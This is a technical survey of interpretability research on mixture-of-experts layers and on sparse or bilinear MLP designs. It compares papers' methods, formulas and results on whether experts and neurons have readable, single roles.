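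The cluster count may also overstate how many operations an expert performs, because it groups features by the topic of their descriptions and one operation could apply to many topics. An expert that only closes brackets might occupy three clusters if it does so in LaTeX, Java and web pages. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that experts may group inputs by the processing they need, and call for tests of this. Preprocessor directives and spices have no obvious operation in common, but a few examples don't show how often such combinations occur.

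They also assigned each feature to only one expert, to find what distinguishes the experts. If several experts respond to closely related code, each keeps only some of the relevant features, and the rest of its list may be weaker features from other topics. This could raise the count, although the SAEs provided at least 32,768 features to choose from.

### Why the label scores disagree

Lasy and colleagues also used their features to write a description of each expert that could list several purposes. They compared these descriptions with labels written by Herbst and colleagues' method, which scored far lower here than in the original study:

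| | Herbst and colleagues' test | Lasy and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | Passages where the expert had its strongest effects | Any passage with a token sent to the expert |
| Share of positive examples | 50% | 15% |
| F1 from always answering yes | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Herbst-style labels, OLMoE | Mostly above 0.8 | 0.31 on average |
| Multi-purpose descriptions, OLMoE | – | 0.60 on average |

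The scorer in the newer test was also stricter about what counted as a match, so the absolute numbers aren't comparable. The ranking within Lasy and colleagues' test is still informative. On OLMoE, 19% of the single-label descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero.

The two tests measure different things. Herbst and colleagues' labels can accurately describe the passages where an expert matters most without describing most of the tokens it processes. The expert barely changes the residual stream for some of those tokens, so a complete description of routing may include a lot of detail about processing that hardly affects the model.

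### What experts write

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, avoid part of this problem by studying what experts contribute to the layer's output. They trained SAEs on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because the output is a weighted sum over experts, they could split each SAE feature's activation exactly:

activation = g₁(w·E₁(x)) + g₂(w·E₂(x)) + … + b

where w and b are the SAE's weights and bias for that feature. In the earlier example, the router's weights were 0.73 and 0.27. If w·E₁(x) is 4 and w·E₂(x) is 1, the first expert contributes 2.92 and the second 0.27, so the first is responsible for 92% of the total apart from the bias.

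Real contributions were also more concentrated than the router's weights. In layer 30, the highest-weighted expert had 23% of the router's weight on average, but the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions. Zhuo and colleagues count an expert as dominating a feature if its average share is at least 20%. By this measure, 85–93% of features had one or two dominant experts, and most pairs of experts had almost no features in common.

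Descriptions of these features suggested narrower specialities than earlier studies of routing found. One expert dealt mainly with Java and Android, another with front-end web code, and a third with geography and weather. This is the best evidence that experts have coherent roles. It covers output features across the whole layer rather than a few extreme passages for each expert.

But it doesn't show that each expert has only one role. The SAE for each layer has about a million features, so an average expert dominates thousands of them. Word clouds and short labels emphasise the most common themes and can hide a smaller group of unrelated ones. Even when a feature belongs almost entirely to one expert, that expert can have many other features about something else.

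Zhuo and colleagues' results may also differ from Lasy and colleagues' because the models differ. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and gpt-oss-20b has 32, so each gpt-oss expert has to handle a wider range of inputs. The number of experts doesn't explain the mixture in OLMoE as easily, since OLMoE has 64 per layer.

### Which claims conflict

A mixed expert can have clean neurons. For example, if half of an expert's neurons responded only to spices and the other half only to preprocessor directives, each neuron would have one meaning, but the expert would serve two unrelated purposes. Herbst and colleagues would find very clean neurons with their probes, and Lasy and colleagues would correctly find a mixed expert.

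Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found something similar in six MoE models. For each of several kinds of text, including code, medicine and mathematics, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to the layer's output. Two samples shared 58–74% of these neurons if they were the same kind of text, and 15–24% if they were not. Most of the neurons specific to one kind of text were in 13–23% of the experts, and the router sent more of that text to those experts. But these experts also contained neurons for other kinds of text.

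This helps explain why studies of routing disagree. An expert can receive extra medical text because it has many medical neurons, and still do a lot of other work. A model can also have a few widely used experts alongside more specialised ones, which is how Wang, Xu and colleagues describe their results.

The dispute is over Herbst and colleagues' claim that each expert performs one describable task. Lasy and colleagues' results contradict the claim if it covers everything the router sends to an expert, but both groups could be right if it covers only an expert's largest effects. OLMoE would be a good model for settling this because both groups studied it. Researchers could sample from all the tokens an expert processes, weight each token by how much the expert changes the output, and measure how much of that change one label explains. They would need to group the examples by operation as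 well as by topic.

Whether experts are readable matters most when people want to change a model. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which disabling a small set of experts switched a model's safety refusals on or off. This shows that those experts contribute to refusals, but they may also have other functions. Removing an expert because of its label could therefore damage abilities the label doesn't cover.

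## Expert layers redesigned to be readable

Herbst and colleagues found that single neurons in ordinary MoE layers often respond mostly to one concept. Whole experts, however, tend to mix unrelated topics. Several teams have redesigned the layer to make it easier to interpret. MoE-X activates fewer neurons inside each expert, Monet uses hundreds of thousands of tiny experts, and Mixture of Decoders replaces a layer in an existing dense model.

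### An expert layer as one wide MLP

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, based MoE-X on the fact that an MoE layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP with mostly inactive neurons. Expert j computes a list of neuron values zⱼ and multiplies it by an output matrix Wⱼ. The layer adds up the results using the router's weights:

y = g₁W₁z₁ + g₂W₂z₂ + … + g_N W_N z_N

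Each g is a single number, so it makes no difference whether it multiplies the expert's output or its neuron values. Putting the matrices side by side and stacking the scaled neuron values gives

y = [W₁ W₂ … W_N] × [g₁z₁; g₂z₂; …; g_N z_N]

which is the output step of an ordinary MLP. Suppose there are four experts with two neurons each, and the router gives the first two experts weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first expert's neurons are 3 and 1 and the second's are 1 and 0, the wide MLP's eight neurons have the values 2.19, 0.73, 0.27, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.

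These scaled values are the ones to interpret, because they determine what each neuron adds to the output. But the neurons inside an active expert can still be dense and polysemantic.

Yang and colleagues first used chess to check whether width and sparsity help. They trained eight-layer models to predict the next character in game records, which list the moves without showing the board, so a model has to infer where the pieces are. Researchers can then look for 768 yes-or-no facts, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

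Coverage measures how well single neurons match these facts. For each fact, the researchers found the neuron and threshold that predicted it with the highest F1, then averaged the scores. A model with 8,192 neurons per MLP scored 0.53, while a model with 2,048 neurons per MLP and an SAE, similar in total size, scored 0.45. Widening the MLP may therefore be a better use of parameters than adding an SAE. However, the SAE had only 4,096 features, and choosing the best unit from a larger set tends to raise the score.

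### Choosing the sparsest experts

MoE-X makes two changes to a standard MoE layer. Its experts use ReLU instead of GELU, a smoother function that rarely outputs exactly zero. Its router favours the experts that will have the fewest active neurons.

Running every expert to count its active neurons would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates the number. For each input channel i, it takes the average μᵢ and variance σᵢ² of that channel's weights across the expert's neurons. If the weights follow a normal distribution, a neuron's value before the ReLU is also normally distributed, with mean m and variance s²:

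m = μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ + …

s² = σ₁²x₁² + σ₂²x₂² + …

The expected share of active neurons is Φ(m/s), the probability that a standard normal variable is below m/s. The router's score can be written as

score = 1 − 2Φ(m/s)

For three experts with 2,048 neurons each, the scores might be:

| m/s | Expected active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 325 | 0.68 |
| −0.5 | 632 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 |

If the layer uses two experts, it picks the first two and converts their scores into weights of 0.57 and 0.43. The averages and variances don't depend on the token, so the program can compute them once per batch. By Yang and colleagues' count, this adds about 2% to the operations needed to route 100,000 tokens.

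This router has no weights of its own. Its scores depend on the experts' input weights, so when training makes an expert more likely to be chosen, it also makes that expert sparser. With ReLU experts, the new router reduced the average number of active neurons from about 313 to 166. But an expert might have few active neurons because it is irrelevant to the token. The formula scores such an expert the same way as a useful one, so the design relies on the prediction loss to make the sparsest experts useful.

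### How MoE-X scored

The main chess comparison adds a stricter measure, reconstruction. It measures how well the whole board can be recovered by combining only the neurons whose activation correctly indicates a fact at least 95% of the time.

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE with ReLU experts | – | 0.418 | 0.829 |
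| MoE-X (ReLU experts and new router) | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Ordinary routing accounts for nearly all of the gain in coverage, and ReLU accounts for most of the further gain in reconstruction. The new router adds only about 0.01 to each score.

The dense model and the MoE models each compute 4,096 neurons per token. But the MoE models have 16,384 in total, so there are again more neurons to choose from when computing the measures. The 8,192-neuron dense model in the earlier test also had higher coverage than MoE-X, although it computed twice as many neurons per token.

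Yang and colleagues gave MoE-X another advantage by starting it from a trained dense model instead of random weights. When they trained it from scratch, its reconstruction score was 0.657, slightly below the 0.674 of a dense model with extra training, though its coverage was slightly higher (0.398 compared with 0.377). They argue that training from scratch is unfair to an MoE, since each expert learns from only a quarter of the tokens when two of eight are active. Even so, the large gain in reconstruction depends on the dense starting point.

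The MoE-X language models were trained on web text in two sizes, with 180 million and 555 million active parameters. On one collection of web pages, the smaller model had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for GPT-2 small and 18.4 for an ordinary MoE. GPT-2 small has only 124 million parameters, so its higher perplexity partly reflects its size.

The researchers also scored automatically written descriptions of 1,000 randomly chosen neurons, testing them on weak activations as well as strong ones. The small MoE-X matched an SAE on GPT-2 small, and the medium one did better. Because the SAE came from the small GPT-2, the medium model's better score could reflect its size as well as its design. One neuron responded to times of day and another to currency symbols before numbers. These descriptions identify when a neuron is active, but the researchers didn't change any neurons in these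 tests to see what they do.

### Monet: 262,144 experts from 1,024 parts

If experts mix topics because there are too few of them, one solution is to use many more. An earlier design called PEER makes each expert a single neuron. A million such experts in a layer with 2,048 channels require about 4.3 billion parameters, which is too many to repeat in every layer.

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, reduced the memory by assembling experts from shared parts. In one version, each layer stores 512 input matrices Uᵢ and 512 output matrices Vⱼ. Any input matrix can combine with any output matrix, so there are 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible experts (biases left out):

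Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼσ(Uᵢx)

Storing them separately would take 512 times as much memory. The router chooses the two halves separately, and an expert's weight is the product of its halves' weights, gᵢ and rⱼ. The program never has to build the individual experts, because their weighted sum can be rearranged as

Σⱼ rⱼVⱼ (Σᵢ gᵢσ(Uᵢx))

It mixes the results from the input matrices once and gives the same mixture to every output matrix. (Monet does this with several sets of routing weights and adds the results.)

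Because of this shortcut, the experts aren't independent. If a token selects five input matrices and four output matrices, it activates all 20 combinations, whether or not each one is relevant. Every expert also shares its input matrix with 511 others and its output matrix with another 511.

Monet also doesn't save computation the way an ordinary MoE does, because it processes all the stored parts for every token and gives the unselected ones a weight of zero. It has too many experts for grouping tokens by expert to be practical.

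Park and colleagues trained Monet and dense Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each. The table gives their average scores on eight benchmarks, with no examples in the prompt. In the vertical version, each stored part provides half of an expert's neurons and half of its output channels, instead of a whole input or output matrix.

| Dense model | Monet model | Dense | Monet, vertical | Monet, input and output halves |
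|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million | 850 million | 46.3% | 45.3% | 44.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.4 billion | 48.4% | 47.8% | 46.3% |
| 3.8 billion | 4.1 billion | 52.0% | 51.1% | 50.3% |

The vertical version scored about one point lower than slightly smaller dense models. This gap is modest, and it didn't grow steadily with size.

### Removing knowledge by switching experts off

Monet's experts can look very specific. One responds to US states and another to chemical compounds. Two respond to the token "Bay", one in names such as "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian". But these examples show only the tokens with the highest routing scores, not what else activates each expert. Park and colleagues also had a Monet model describe its own experts. For one that responds to the word "cartilage", the model described a thin, protective membrane around tissues and organs, which is only roughly right.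 Park and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested such descriptions quantitatively.

The stronger evidence comes from removing experts. Park and colleagues took a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on code and switched off the experts used mainly for one programming language. They then measured how often the model solved a problem in at least one of 100 attempts.

| Language removed | Change in that language (points) | Average change in the other five (points) |
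|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |

These effects are large and selective, so the chosen experts matter more for one language than for the others. However, each test removed a whole group of experts, so it doesn't establish that any single expert has one meaning.

The results for school subjects were weaker. Park and colleagues counted an expert as a specialist in one of 14 subject areas if the router used it at least twice as much for that area as for any other. Removing an area's specialists lowered accuracy in that area by 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points, with the largest drop in chemistry. Accuracy in other areas usually changed less. Accuracy had little room to fall, because a Monet model of this size answers only about 35% of the exam's four-choice questions correctly,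 and guessing would get 25%.

No experts in OLMoE qualified as specialists under the same rule, which fits the earlier evidence that ordinary experts rarely match school subjects. Park and colleagues instead removed OLMoE's most-used expert for each area, so the OLMoE and Monet tests aren't equivalent. In a dense Llama model, the rule selected about 6% of neurons per area, compared with 2.2% of experts in Monet, so the dense model lost a larger share of its units.

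Switching off 4.1% of experts, chosen because their use rose with the toxicity of the text, lowered the probability of toxic output after toxic prompts from 93% to 77%, with no change in average benchmark scores. Switching off 14.4% lowered it to 56%, and the benchmark average fell by about one point. Much of the toxic behaviour therefore remained, in other experts or other parts of the model.

Monet did badly in Yang and colleagues' chess comparison, the closest thing to an independent test of it. Its better version scored 0.312 on coverage and 0.528 on reconstruction, both below the dense model's scores, although it also had a slightly lower loss. Yang and colleagues suspect that assembling experts from shared parts prevents them from working independently. But the chess scores measure individual hidden units, while Park and colleagues' claims are about experts, so the result doesn't contradict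 the removal tests.

### Mixture of Decoders

Both MoE-X and Monet require training a new language model. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a layer to imitate one MLP in an existing model, as a transcoder does. A transcoder allows only K active neurons per token, and each writes one fixed vector, so its output can combine only K directions. When K is small enough for the transcoder to be readable, K directions often aren't enough to match the original layer.

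A Mixture of Decoders layer makes whole matrices sparse instead of neurons. It computes a dense list of neuron values z, as the original MLP does, then passes it through K of N output matrices:

y = a₁W₁z + a₂W₂z + … + a_N W_N z

All but K of the weights a are zero. Storing N separate matrices would be impossible at the scale they wanted. For Llama-3.2-3B they used 86,015 experts, which would need 2.16 trillion parameters in a single layer. So all experts share one matrix D, and each has only a short list cₙ of multipliers, one per output channel:

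Wₙz = cₙ ∗ (Dz)

where ∗ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The whole layer then simplifies to

y = (a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + a_N c_N) ∗ (Dz)

Suppose Dz is (2, 1, −1) and two experts are active, one with multipliers (1, 0.5, 2) and weight 0.6, the other with multipliers (−1, 3, 1) and weight 0.2. The combined multipliers are (0.4, 0.9, 1.4), so the output is (0.8, 0.9, −1.4).

As long as none of an expert's multipliers is zero, its matrix has the same rank as D, so it can write in as many independent directions. The design grew out of *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), which also stores many experts in compressed form but usually limits their rank. In a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the earlier design fitted 256 experts per layer into 57 million MLP parameters instead of 14.5 billion, and the loss rose only from 2.876 to 2.893. The low rank was more of a problem for imitating existing layers.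 When Oldfield and colleagues reduced the rank there, the model's loss rose noticeably but stayed well below the loss with transcoders.

The Mixture of Decoders paper compares 108 sparse layers trained across four language models, varying K, the number of active units, and comparing layers with about the same number of parameters. At every level of sparsity, Mixture of Decoders preserved the original model's predictions better than transcoders did. With the fewest active units, its error in reproducing the MLP's output was up to ten times smaller than theirs.

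### Whether the accurate replacement is easier to read

Accuracy is less informative here than for a transcoder. The replacement has as many dense neurons as the original MLP and an output matrix of the same size, so one always-active expert could nearly copy the original layer without making it more readable. Something similar happened in training, where the layers learned to send every token through one shared expert and use the others for more specific adjustments. Oldfield and colleagues prevented this by varying K at random during training, which increased error only slightly.

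The experts' effects are also harder to describe. A transcoder feature always writes the same vector, which researchers can read from the weights. An expert here rescales the dense neurons' output, so its effect changes from token to token, and a label that explains when it is active may not explain what it does.

Oldfield and colleagues looked for single experts that could identify news topics, programming languages and other properties of a text. The experts did about as well as transcoder features on 24 of these tasks, and perhaps slightly worse on 10 tasks about people's surnames. The researchers also increased the strength of 100 experts, one at a time, while the model was writing. Two language models rated how much the resulting texts had in common and how fluent they were, and the scores were again similar to those for transcoders. The experts therefore seem about as specialised as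 transcoder features. They form a more accurate layer, but each expert's effect is less simple than a feature's.

The designs differ in how far researchers have tested them and in what they cost:

| Design | Largest language model | Speed or memory | Evidence for readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilinear Mixture of Experts | 124 million parameters | About the same parameters and arithmetic as dense MLPs | Examples in text, interventions in image models |
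| MoE-X | 555 million active parameters | Operation counts for the router | Automated scores and examples |
| Monet | 4.1 billion parameters | 512 times less expert memory than separate experts | Examples and interventions |
| Mixture of Decoders | 3 billion parameters | About 48 hours on one A100 to train the replacement | Probes, interventions and examples |

The multilinear design was tested in image classifiers by switching off one expert at a time. As the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024, the damage became more concentrated on a single class of image.

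Mixture of Decoders also makes the model slower to run. In Llama-3.2-3B, scoring all 86,015 experts takes about 264 million multiplications per token, 3.5 times as many as the whole original MLP. Oldfield and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical router could reduce this computation.

### Later work on small and removable experts

*Interpretable by Construction*, a progress report on an independent project, builds on PEER and Monet. It groups tiny experts into pools, which came to specialise in areas such as code and biomedical text. The models have fewer than a billion parameters and trained for less than a day on one or two GPUs. According to the report, the individual experts haven't yet been shown to be monosemantic.

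A commenter on the report points out how superposition could go unnoticed in such experts. One expert might be active alone for "dog" and another alone for "cat", while both together mean "bird". Each would still look fairly clean in a list of examples. The commenter suggests training the experts to imitate a fixed target instead of rewarding better predictions without limit. Mixture of Decoders already does this, but Monet and MoE-X don't.

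*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) assigns a purpose to certain experts in advance by moving hazardous knowledge in existing MoE models into experts that developers can remove. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the version prepared for release scored 80.8% on a test of hazardous biology knowledge with these experts and 32.4% without them. Its score on MMLU, the general exam, fell only from 80.1% to 77.2%. In one check at an earlier stage, removing the chosen experts lowered the hazardous-knowledge score by 15.1 points, while removing the same number of random experts raised it by 0.7 points, which suggests that the drop depends on which experts are removed.

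The separation weakened with further training. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, the Qwen3.5 model without the chosen experts scored 42.8% on the biology test, about ten points higher than before. Developers would therefore need to retest the separation after each round of training.

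## Changing the neuron: softmax linear units, top-k activations and bilinear layers

MoE-X, Monet and Mixture of Decoders all divide a layer into experts. Other designs keep a single dense MLP and change only the activation function σ between its matrix multiplications. The multiplications take most of the computing time and still run efficiently on tensor cores, so changing σ need not slow the model much.

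Softmax linear units and top-k activations are meant to give each neuron one meaning, whereas bilinear layers remove the nonlinearity σ so that researchers can analyse the weights even if individual neurons have no particular meaning.

### Softmax linear units

At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function with one that makes neurons compete. They started from GELU, which is close to x × sigmoid(1.7x) and treats each neuron separately. In their version, called SoLU, each neuron's value depends on all the others:

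SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one, and gives far more weight to the largest numbers. With four neurons, it works like this:

| Before | Softmax weights | After | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.25 each | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 4 | 1 |

Both lists start with the same length (the square root of the sum of the squares). SoLU leaves the first almost unchanged but shrinks the second to a quarter of its original length. A concept therefore has much more effect if it uses one neuron than if it is spread over four.

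On its own, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller, and the effect was worse in larger models. Adding a LayerNorm (a normalisation step) straight after SoLU fixed this. Elhage and colleagues trained models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, and at every size the loss matched that of an ordinary model between 5% smaller and 5% larger. Training slowed by less than 1%.

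To compare readability, team members rated 60 neurons from each of five SoLU models and 60 from each matching ordinary model, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages that strongly activated it. A neuron passed if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons passed, compared with about 60% of SoLU neurons. In the 64-layer model the rates were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated ideas, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. They also tested a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. It scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU may not account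 for all of the improvement.

Some neurons were very specific. Three responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, and another responded to numbers only when they were counts of people. SoLU helped most in the early layers, where the team had previously made almost no progress.

### What the extra normalisation lets through

LayerNorm subtracts the average from a list of values and divides by their standard deviation, so it can undo the shrinking that SoLU relies on. Take a concept spread over four neurons (learned scaling left out):

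| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Before SoLU | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| After SoLU | 0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06 |
| After LayerNorm | 1, −1, 1, −1 |

The next matrix receives the original pattern at full strength, but the raters looked at values before the LayerNorm, where such a pattern appears only as small numbers.

Elhage and colleagues suspect that LayerNorm restored performance at least partly by letting superposition back in. If so, SoLU would make some concepts easier to find while hiding others. In an informal check that was not blind, one researcher sorted about a thousand passages to test a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. LayerNorm may also have helped by keeping activations at a suitable size, which is why the team first added it.

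In a note added later, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about the ratings too. A neuron's strongest activations can hide its other meanings, and the risk is greater in a design that encourages clean strong activations. The rise from 35% to 60% shows that more neurons look readable at their strongest activations, but not that more of them have a single meaning.

### Keeping only the largest activations

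SoLU shrinks weak activations but rarely makes them exactly zero. ReLU produces exact zeros, which is why MoE-X uses it inside its experts. Top-k goes further by keeping only the k largest values. Gao and colleagues use a mild form of top-k in their weight-sparse models, while Korznikov and colleagues use a severe one, with eight active neurons out of 8,192.

As reported earlier, the descriptions of Korznikov and colleagues' neurons were much more accurate than descriptions of neurons in ordinary models. The team also examined 20 randomly chosen neurons at several levels of activation, which partly avoids the weakness in the SoLU ratings. Each responded to something specific, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

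To measure what this sparsity costs, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and numbers of active neurons. The losses roughly followed

loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

where M is the number of neurons divided by the number of channels, and K is the number of active neurons. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLP 2.3 times as wide brings it back down.

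Going from a fully dense layer to eight active neurons takes more computation. The sparse model needed 8,192 neurons to match a dense one with 1,024, and the program has to compute all 8,192 values before it can pick the eight largest. Even if it then skipped every inactive neuron, the MLP would need about four times as much arithmetic as the dense one. Very wide layers also waste neurons. In the widest model with eight active neurons, 23% of all neurons were dead, even though the training program kept restarting inactive ones.

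Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied top-k to the outputs of whole layers instead of to MLP neurons. All but the last two layers kept only 64 of their 1,024 or 2,048 channels active. Top-k acts on each channel separately, which creates a pressure for channels to specialise that is normally absent. One channel represented work, and strengthening it made the model write about work.

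The channels also responded to a narrower range of tokens than in ordinary models, although a channel that is usually zero will tend to look selective for that reason alone. The cost was high:

| Model with 2,048 channels | Perplexity | Easy science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 24 layers | 9.33 | 64% |
| Top-k, 24 layers | 11.63 | 33% |
| Ordinary, 8 layers | 11.22 | 58% |

Takahashi and colleagues' top-k model did worse than an ordinary model with a third as many layers, which contradicts their conclusion that their models keep their original capabilities.

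### Whether GPUs can skip inactive neurons

Most current language models use the three-matrix MLP mentioned earlier, known as a gated MLP:

output = P(Wx ∗ σ(Vx))

Here ∗ again multiplies two lists entry by entry. The list σ(Vx) is called the gate. When σ is ReLU and a neuron's gate is zero, the neuron's output is zero, so the program can skip its row in W and its column in P.

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, wrote GPU code that does this. They also added a penalty on the size of the neurons' values, as in a sparse autoencoder, to push more of them to zero. These are their results for models with 1.5 billion parameters, where SiLU is the smooth function that many current models use:

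| Activation | Active neurons per layer, out of 5,632 | Loss | Average benchmark score | Tokens read per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 5,632 | 2.240 | 47.1% | 116.5 |
| ReLU | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% | 117.1 |
| ReLU with penalty | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% | 138.0 |

About 99.5% of the neurons were inactive, but the model ran only 18% faster. The program has to compute the whole gate, a third of the MLP's arithmetic, to find out which neurons are active. Attention takes as long as before. The active neurons also differ from token to token, so the remaining work can't use the tensor cores efficiently.

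Much of Cetin and colleagues' achievement was avoiding the overhead of ordinary sparse code, which writes out all the gate values and then reads them back to collect the nonzero ones. Their code collects the nonzero values within each tile as soon as the GPU has computed it, before the results go to main memory.

The speedup grew with model size, from 17% at 0.5 billion parameters to 20.5% at two billion. Training ranged from 1.5% slower to 21.9% faster, and the largest gain came partly from a bigger batch. Training is harder to speed up because some tokens activate more than ten times the average number of neurons. The program therefore stores those tokens' activations densely and the rest in compact form.

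The number of active neurons also varied in an understandable way. Predictable fragments of web addresses activated the fewest, while informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most. These counts show where the model does more computation, but not what any neuron represents.

Some models have very sparse activations without a sparsity penalty. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that about 92% of the MLP activations in Nemotron-H, one of the hybrid models mentioned earlier, are zero. It proposes storing only the nonzero values, plus one bit per neuron to mark whether it is active. With 16-bit numbers, that takes about 2.3 bits per neuron instead of 16, before overheads. This saves memory during training, which allows larger batches or longer texts.

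Zero activations alone don't make neurons readable. Korznikov and colleagues' dense models also used ReLU, but their neurons were much harder to describe. Cetin and colleagues' penalty leaves about as few active neurons as top-k does, so their models would be good for testing whether a fast sparse layer is also readable.

### Removing the activation function

In a bilinear layer, the designer takes the gated MLP and leaves out σ:

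output = P(Wx ∗ Vx)

*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits Lee Sharkey with suggesting in 2023 that such layers would be easier to interpret. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, then developed the idea. Each neuron is the product of two weighted sums of the channels. Multiplying these out gives a sum of products of pairs of channels, and adding several neurons together gives another sum of the same kind. Any single output is therefore a quadratic form,

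output = xᵀQx

where Q is a fixed matrix whose entries show how strongly each pair of channels interacts. A ReLU layer has no such matrix, because the set of neurons that contribute changes with the input.

Q can always be made symmetric by dividing each interaction equally between its two entries. It then has perpendicular eigenvectors r₁, r₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and

xᵀQx = λ₁(r₁·x)² + λ₂(r₂·x)² + …

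The pairs of channels have disappeared. Each eigenvector contributes separately, and the size of its eigenvalue shows how much it can matter.

Suppose a layer has two channels and one neuron, and the neuron multiplies the first channel by the second. Its output is x₁x₂, so

```
Q =  0    0.5
     0.5  0
```

The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.5, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −0.5. Substituting them into the formula gives

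x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

| x₁ | x₂ | First eigenvector | Second eigenvector | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If only one channel is active, the two contributions cancel, and if both are active, only the first eigenvector contributes. The layer therefore detects when both channels are on, and a researcher can see this from Q without running the network.

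Another layer might compute the same output with two neurons, (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)², weighted by ¼ and −¼. The neurons are different, but Q and its eigenvectors are the same, so the analysis describes what the layer computes regardless of which neurons it uses.

### Reading digits and negation from the weights

Pearce and colleagues first tried this on networks with one bilinear layer that recognise handwritten digits. Each digit had its own Q with up to 512 eigenvectors, but only a few had large eigenvalues. For the digit 5, the two most important eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

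The eigenvectors were less clean when Pearce and colleagues trained the network without random noise in the images. Some focused on stray pixels near the edges, which revealed overfitting. The team used those eigenvectors to design patterns of edge pixels that made the network misread digits.

In a harder test, the team trained a network to recognise images similar to a particular picture of a 1, or to its negative. The weights had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector looked like the picture. Because the network squares the image's dot product with this eigenvector, it detects both the picture and the negative. Other researchers had worked out the same rule from an ordinary network, but they needed the training images and a hint.

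Language models are harder to analyze because an output direction in a middle layer has no obvious meaning, whereas each output direction in the digit networks stands for a digit. Pearce and colleagues took the directions for language models from sparse autoencoders, so the method again depended on data and on how well the autoencoders worked.

Pearce and colleagues' main example comes from a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One SAE feature raises the probability of words such as "good" after a negation such as "not". Its matrix Q has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66), much like the two-channel example. The feature requires both a negation and a context that would otherwise lead to a negative word. With only one of these, the contributions of the two eigenvectors mostly cancel. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, and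 even here the two eigenvectors only roughly reproduce the feature's activation, with a correlation of 0.66.

They also checked many features in three language models, the largest with 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active. But the result depended strongly on how long they trained the SAE. In one layer, training 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the SAE's reconstruction error barely changed. Someone using the shorter training run could have concluded that the layer had no simple structure.

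### Loss and scale of bilinear models

Bilinear layers use the same three dense matrices as gated ones, so they run well on existing GPUs. They also predict text nearly as well. Pearce and colleagues compared models with about 30 million parameters, where SwiGLU is the standard gated layer with a smooth σ:

| | Bilinear | Gated with ReLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after the same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
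| Loss after the same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the same loss, but each step took longer. Faster code for SwiGLU could restore its advantage.

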